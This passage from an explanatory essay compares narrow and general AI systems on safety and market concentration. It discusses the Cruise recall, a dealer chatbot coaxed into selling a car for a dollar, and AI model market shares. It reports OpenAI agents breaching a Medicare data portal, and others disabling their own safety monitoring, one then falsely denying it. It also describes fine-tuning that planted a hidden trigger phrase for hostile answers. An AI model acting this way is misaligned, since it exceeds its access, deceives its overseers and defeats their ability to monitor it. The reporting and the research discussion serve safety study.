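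This happened on a street and at a time of day where Cruise had permission to drive. The car was right to stop first, but the second half of the fallback was dangerous because it was suited to an ordinary collision, not one with a person under the car. Limiting the domain had made the fallback predictable, but the car's assessment of the situation was still wrong.

Every Cruise car used the same software, so a single mistake was a problem for the whole fleet, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not at first disclosed that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped all driverless service within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024. Cruise had failed two of the criteria in Aurora's safety case, "proficient" and "trustworthy".

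Cruise never published enough mileage data for a comparison like the one made for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. But the contrast between the two companies in the same city and year suggests that the quality of the software and the company matters at least as much as limits on where the cars can drive.

### General models with narrow instructions

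A company can also limit a general-purpose model by giving it instructions. This is much cheaper than building a narrow system, but it leaves the model's other abilities in place. A customer-service chatbot built on a general-purpose model can still write a fraudulent email if its instructions and filters fail, whereas the software that drives a mine truck can't write one at all. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to write computer code and to agree to sell a car for a dollar.

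The dealer lost nothing because a chatbot can only produce text, but agents can do more damage. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one of the agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

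*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Instructions are a poor safeguard when agents misread them like this. OpenAI suggested the agents may have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

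Nineteen incidents don't give a failure rate without the number of tasks attempted. Agents complete tasks much faster than trucks complete trips, so in principle their developers could measure quite low rates quickly. Three million tasks without an incident would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million. But the formula assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. This assumption is less safe for agents than for trucks, because people trying to misuse an agent will look for requests that make it fail, while road hazards such as fallen tyres aren't aimed at the trucks most likely to miss them.

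### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a model for one job might seem safer than giving it instructions, because it changes the model itself. But the change isn't always confined to the job. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment*, with an experiment on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models:

1. They collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it.
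2. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, none of which discussed ethics or AI.
3. They asked it open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored.

On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave people or suggested dangerous activities. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

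In control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for the code to use in a security class. So the affected model seems to have learned something more general than bad programming habits from examples in which an assistant secretly harms its user.

In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally otherwise. A buyer who tested that model without knowing the phrase would probably have approved it.

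Most companies don't train their models on sabotage, so these results don't mean that specialised models are usually dangerous. Researchers at OpenAI later found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect. But a developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one field can't assume that testing it in that field is enough. A hospital's medical model also needs tests on questions unrelated to medicine, which removes some of the savings expected from using a narrow model.

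### Proposals to keep AI bounded

Some researchers want limits built into a system's design rather than its instructions. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these can be very useful and remain under people's control. A driverless truck, for example, is autonomous but not general, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous.

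Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computation used to train a model, at 10^27 operations, and on the speed at which it runs. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face lighter rules. In the earlier cost comparison, strict liability raises L, the company's loss from a failure, which could change what companies build. In the truck example, the narrow truck became cheaper again once a serious crash cost $50 million.

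The computation cap is harder to defend as a measure of how general a system is, because a huge model trained only on driving could exceed it while a smaller general agent stayed under it. A fixed cap would also restrict less each year, as developers keep getting the same ability from less computation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes limiting an AI's autonomy rather than its domain. It describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It could know about every subject, so it would be narrow only in what it does.

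A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the supervisor wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. If a person spends $2 worth of time reviewing each blocked action, these false alarms cost $20 a day. A bank might pay that to protect its customers' accounts, but someone using an agent to book restaurants would not.

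Critics of both proposals usually reply that competition rewards companies for widening a system's scope, as Gwern argued about tools and agents. The commercial record mostly supports this. Aurora, Waymo and Kodiak have all tried to expand their domains, and the newest consumer products are personal agents that combine broad knowledge with the ability to act. A question-answering system is also easy to turn into an agent, because a competitor can ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then have ordinary software carry out the answer.

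Companies accept limits when exceeding them would be expensive. Tesla kept its taxis inside mapped areas because it expected regulators to intervene after a single injury. Competition is therefore a strong objection to relying on voluntary restraint but a weaker one to liability rules that apply to every company. Such rules would still have to cover developers in other countries, and neither proposal has a proven way to do that.

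### What each kind of limit protects against

Keeping a vehicle to certain roads protects people on all other roads, even if the software is bad. A truck that never enters a school zone can't hit a child there. People on the permitted roads still depend on how well the system drives, and they benefit mainly indirectly, because the developer could test the system more thoroughly there.

Restricting a general-purpose model's access makes it more like a narrow system than instructing it to stay within limits does. A hospital could give a clinical assistant a login that can read patient records but not change them. The assistant then couldn't alter a prescription after misreading a request, unless it also found a way around the hospital's security. The drawback is that a doctor has to enter every change, which adds another handover. Instructions alone are good enough where the worst outcome is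 an embarrassing reply.

Leaving an ability out of a model is the most dependable way to limit it, but this prevents only the harms that require that ability. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, changed their system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic. The danger came from designing molecules, which was the only thing the system could do.

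## Market-share and cost data: what each outcome means for concentration

People who favour narrow AI often make a political argument as well as a safety one. They say narrow systems would spread income and control among many companies, while general systems would concentrate most of both in a few. The market data support the claim about general systems much better than the claim about narrow ones.

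### What makes an AI supplier large

In his 2019 essay *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson treats the problem as a question about firm size. Firms constantly choose whether to make something or buy it from another firm. Making it is usually better when it has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson says this is partly why most scholars, unlike Marx and Engels, don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

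The essay distinguishes two kinds of "lumpiness". Tasks are lumpy when one service can do a wide set of them much more efficiently than separate services could, which leads to a few broad products. Innovation is lumpy when progress comes in steps large enough to put one team far ahead, which can leave one company dominant even if everything it sells is narrow.

Hanson doubts that either kind will be extreme, but quotes critics of Drexler who expect services with similar needs to merge into one system. Language models have fit the critics' prediction so far. However, a company that sells software to law firms can rent a language model by the token, under a simple contract, so the make-or-buy argument still explains why a company like Harvey can exist without training its own large model.

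*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a related result from a mathematical model of firms that use AI. In the model, each firm grows to the size with the highest output per unit of size. That size depends on how well the firm's members coordinate, not on how competent they are, so smarter AI would produce larger firms only if it also made coordination easier. The result depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast.

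*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds stronger reasons to expect large suppliers. The developer of a general model pays a very large fixed cost to train it, a much smaller one to fine-tune it for each application, and a low cost each time someone uses it, so the average cost falls as sales grow. The developer can also spread the training cost over many applications, such as copyediting, holiday planning and checking code, while the developer of a narrow model has only one application.

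A rough formula gives the number of suppliers a market can support:

maximum number of suppliers = M / F

M is the suppliers' combined yearly earnings after running costs, and F is the fixed cost each supplier pays per year to stay competitive. In a hypothetical market where M is $80 billion and F is $20 billion, there is room for four suppliers. If F triples while M doubles, there is room for only two. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster.

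They also consider whether the market might "tip" to one or two companies, as many online platform markets did after years of losses. Large fixed costs and customers' reluctance to switch make this more likely. Network effects are weaker than on a social network, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User data helps improve the models but isn't the main reason they get better.

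The prediction already has a mixed record. An earlier version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described OpenAI as the clear leader and a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models. Just over a year later, 16 companies and laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and the revised version described fierce competition.

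### Measuring concentration among model providers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives larger companies disproportionate weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

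Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on company spending, gives shares for the developer interfaces through which businesses rent models. Anthropic had 55 percent of this spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The other 5 percent adds at most 25 points, even if one company has all of it. A year earlier the three shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, and the index was between 2,770 and 2,914. The market went from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized competitors to about two and a half.

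Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need checking against other sources. *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey report by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives OpenAI the largest share of companies' spending on models, at about 56 percent. The technology managers surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each. a16z has also invested in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes.

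| What the shares measure | Three shares | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on developer interfaces, 2025 (Menlo) | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Spending on developer interfaces, 2026 (Menlo) | 55, 31, 9 | 4,067 to 4,092 |
| Spending on models, as managers expected for 2026 (a16z) | 53, 18, 18 | 3,457 to 3,578 |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 (VentureBeat) | 33, 24, 11 | At least 1,773 |

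Both investors' surveys show a highly concentrated market, though each ranks the investor's own portfolio company first. The index is much lower in the last row, which comes from *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). That survey gave 162 companies equal weight, regardless of spending, and Anthropic came well behind OpenAI and Google.

Counting tokens instead of dollars makes an even bigger difference. Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to different models, recorded Anthropic with 65.1 percent of spending in July 2026 but only 30 percent of tokens. Anthropic alone therefore adds more than 4,200 points to the index when shares are measured by spending, but only 900 when they are measured by tokens. The second-largest supplier by tokens was DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple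 of AI' as it grabs most revenue* says Anthropic's price per token was 4.4 times the average across all providers, but the shares imply that it was 4.4 times the average of the other providers and about 2.2 times the overall average.

High concentration doesn't prove that a company can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a rising concentration index may only mean that efficient firms are winning customers. Falling prices suggest that competition among model providers is still strong. Anthropic gained share during a year of price cuts, which is hard to explain if its customers had no alternatives.

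The shares also change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 41 percent to 39 in data on card and bill payments by American companies that use the payment firm Ramp, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). By August, OpenAI was gaining again in data covering more than 70,000 companies, according to Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026).

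A large change in market share doesn't necessarily mean many customers switched. Menlo Ventures estimates that all company spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in a year, to $177 billion. If spending on developer interfaces grew at the same rate, Google's sales of them more than doubled while its share fell from 21 to 9 percent. Its share could have fallen mostly because new spending went to its rivals.

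### The cost of staying at the front

Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model in 2023, cost $130 million. It found that the cost of training leading models had been growing two- to threefold a year. At those rates, training a leading model in 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $3.5 billion. Estimates like this usually cover only the final training run and leave out failed experiments and salaries, which a new competitor would also have to pay for.

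Total spending on development is far higher. According to Menlo Ventures, each dollar spent on developing models in 2026 generated $1.70 of revenue. If the revenue is the $177 billion that companies spent, the industry spent about $104 billion on developing models. The ratio of revenue to development spending was still better than a company could expect if fixed costs always grew faster than sales. By the earlier formula, the market could have supported more suppliers than the year before, provided development costs grew less than fivefold. Yet spending became more concentrated, so fixed costs alone don't explain the change. Customers seem to have moved towards the models they considered best.

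Nolan reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in that much revenue. The figure overstates what a newcomer would have to pay, because much of the computing will serve customers rather than train models. But it shows how much the leaders are spending to reserve chips and power. If demand is lower than expected, these commitments could also contribute to the leaders' failure.

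xAI reached the top three in a widely used chatbot ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is open to anyone able to spend enough. But Elon Musk founded xAI, and very few people can raise money as he can.

Open models offer a cheaper way to compete. The best ones are Chinese and trail the best closed models, by about three months on average according to a late 2025 estimate from Epoch AI. According to Menlo Ventures, open models' share of companies' usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, but their share of spending stayed at 4 percent. If both figures cover the same customers, closed models cost between five and six times as much per unit of use as open ones.

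Customers pay that premium mainly for models no more than six months old, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. If open models are about six months behind, most of Anthropic's sales are of models that open developers haven't matched yet. The leaders have to release a better model every few months to keep their position, and a company that stopped could lose its premium within a year. The market is therefore more competitive than its Herfindahl index suggests, as long as somebody keeps paying to train open models and giving them away.

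### Narrow markets with few suppliers

A narrow market can be more concentrated than the market for general models. Komatsu and Caterpillar dominated driverless mine haulage outside China for years. Any market with only two suppliers scores at least 5,000 on the Herfindahl index, above the 4,067 for language models.

A narrow system may cost less to develop, but its market is also smaller, so it may not support more suppliers. Aurora would need about 5,000 subscription trucks to cover its research spending, so a market of 20,000 driverless trucks could support at most four companies that spent as much. Every developer also has to gather safety evidence from its own miles of driving, which adds to the fixed cost.

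Some mines with mixed fleets are still tied to one supplier. According to Krishnan, 19 Komatsu trucks at the Salobo copper mine in Brazil run autonomously, but the Caterpillar trucks still have drivers. The mine could add a second system, replace the trucks or fit equipment from an independent supplier, but each option means more training and safety work.

Competition has been growing. CiDi, a Chinese company, reports more than 1,900 driverless trucks in nearly 40 mines, and SANY, also Chinese, has shipped its first fleet to South America. Skillings, a mining publication, reports that EACON fits its system to several makers' trucks.

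The measured concentration of the driverless taxi market depends heavily on how market share is calculated. If Waymo and Tesla were the only operators, the concentration index would be about 5,000 based on their November registrations in Texas, but about 8,400 based on their recent weekly mileage across all cities, because Waymo drives so much more. But a passenger can also take a taxi with a driver, and a mine can go back to hiring drivers. If the market includes these alternatives, the driverless companies have tiny shares and little power over prices.

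Concentration in a narrow market affects fewer industries. Komatsu can be powerful in mining without influencing hospitals or law firms, whereas a company with half the market for general models can affect prices and quality in all these industries. A Herfindahl index for a single market doesn't measure this difference. If narrow systems won everywhere, each industry would probably have its own few suppliers. That would divide power between industries, but it wouldn't necessarily give customers in any one of them much choice.

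Those suppliers might also depend on the same chip maker. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Google, Amazon and others design alternatives, but even a thousand narrow developers would share one powerful supplier if they all trained their models on Nvidia chips.

### Specialised products on other companies' models

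The AI market now consists largely of specialised products that run on a few general models. A model's developer and a specialist both have to invest before customers will pay, and they have to agree on how to divide the revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this as a game with three steps:

1. The developer and the specialist agree on the share of revenue, δ, that the developer will receive.
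2. The developer decides how much to spend on the general model's performance.
3. The specialist decides how much to spend on improving the model for one field.

In one example, the developer brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue equals performance, so if the developer's share is 80 percent, it receives 20 and the specialist receives 5.

Each side invests according to its own share. If costs rise with the square of the improvement, the best choices are:

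- General performance: δ / (2·c_G)
- Specialist's improvement: (1 − δ) / (2·c_S)

Here c_G and c_S measure how expensive improvements are for the developer and the specialist. Suppose that they are half as expensive for the specialist, with c_G at 1/240 and c_S at 1/480, and that all amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Developer's share | Total revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
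|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $120 million | $60 million | None |
| Two-thirds | $160 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Half | $180 million | $75 million | $60 million |

Even a developer that could dictate the terms would give up a third of the revenue here, because that gives the specialist a reason to improve the product. But if the specialist's improvements cost as much as the developer's or more, such a developer does best by keeping all the revenue. So a specialist needs to be able to make some improvements more cheaply than the developer can, for example by using its own legal archive or its access to hospitals.

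When there are several specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that some invest in improving the model, some sell it without improving it, and some stay out of the market. The second group may explain products that add little to a chatbot except a new name. Such products would be the easiest for the model's developer to replace.

The basic game assumes that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. In practice, both have alternatives that strengthen their bargaining positions. A specialist can usually rent another general model or fine-tune an open one, and a developer can sell its own product to the same customers. Most specialists also pay the developer's price per token instead of negotiating a share of revenue. They set their own prices for customers, so they bear the risk that heavy users will cost more to serve than they pay.

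Programming is the clearest case of model developers entering a specialist's market. Menlo Ventures estimates that the leading developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The developers' share therefore rose from about 22 percent to 71 percent. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies hold 70 percent of the market, with one far ahead of the other. If they had equal shares, they would contribute 2,450 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and because their shares are unequal, they contribute more.

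This is a bad sign for specialists that depend on the companies they compete with. Yet the independent coding companies' sales almost tripled, and Cursor has trained its own model on top of an open one. Outside coding, older software companies have kept most of the market for AI applications in several fields, including 91 percent in information technology and 68 percent in human resources. Their existing customers and records seem to protect them for now.

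The leading developers' share of all company spending on AI rose from 50 to 69 percent in the same year. The remaining share fell to 31 percent, but its value rose from $16.5 billion to about $55 billion. Other companies can therefore earn much more even as their share falls.

A model developer has less power over a specialist that can easily switch models. In mid-2025 only 11 percent of teams had changed model provider in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same one, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. The survey can't show whether customers stayed because they felt trapped or because they were satisfied. Begeek's account of the 2026 payment data suggests that companies now change models readily in response to performance and price.

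Agents may make switching harder. Companies can often switch models after some testing if their product only sends text to a model, but they have more to rebuild if it relies on one developer's system for storing an agent's memory, running its tools and checking its permissions. Marshall found that 52 of 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. Anthropic could therefore have the larger share of spending on models while OpenAI has the customers who would find it harder to switch.

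To address some of this, Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for developer interfaces, so that customers can switch more easily, and rules against developers favouring their own products over their customers'. They also note that a combined company can sometimes charge less than two separate ones, because it adds one profit margin instead of two. A ban on model developers selling specialised products could therefore raise prices.

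Products built on the same model can also fail together. Vipra and Korinek warn that a flaw in a widely used model could spread through the economy. Claude Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable to the public in 2026, and any legal, medical or coding product that relied on it had to use something else. A hospital that bought AI tools from five companies might think it had five independent systems when all of them ran on the same model.

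### Capability that isn't for sale

Sales can be concentrated when capability isn't. In November 2024 OpenAI's best chatbot led Google's by 37 points in a ranking based on users' choices between two anonymous answers. The ranking's formula converts a lead of Δ points into a chance of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's model would therefore have won only about 55 percent of the time. Yet Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue because it had started first.

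Market share can also understate a company's lead. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Market-share data doesn't capture these models because they have no customers, so a rival could match everything on sale and still be far behind.

An unreleased model can still be useful to its owner. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a company with better internal models develops the next model faster. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

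How much a company's lead grows depends heavily on how much its internal models speed up its research. Suppose a company starts six months ahead. If its models make its research 10 percent faster than its rivals', its lead grows to a little over eight months after two years. If they make its research twice as fast, the lead grows to two and a half years. The lead grows more slowly if new discoveries become harder to make, or if researchers change jobs and take what they know with them.

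Specialists are at a disadvantage in either case because they can't rent a model that its developer hasn't released. Developers can also choose which customers get a new model first, as OpenAI did when it gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4.

Korinek and Vipra propose giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools, but they recognise that this can conflict with safety. A model that could help someone attack a power grid shouldn't be on general sale just to make the market more competitive. Keeping it internal prevents customers from misusing it in this way, but means that only its developer can use it. Letting outside safety testers examine the model, without letting them use it in their own products, would help with oversight but wouldn't reduce the developer's commercial lead.
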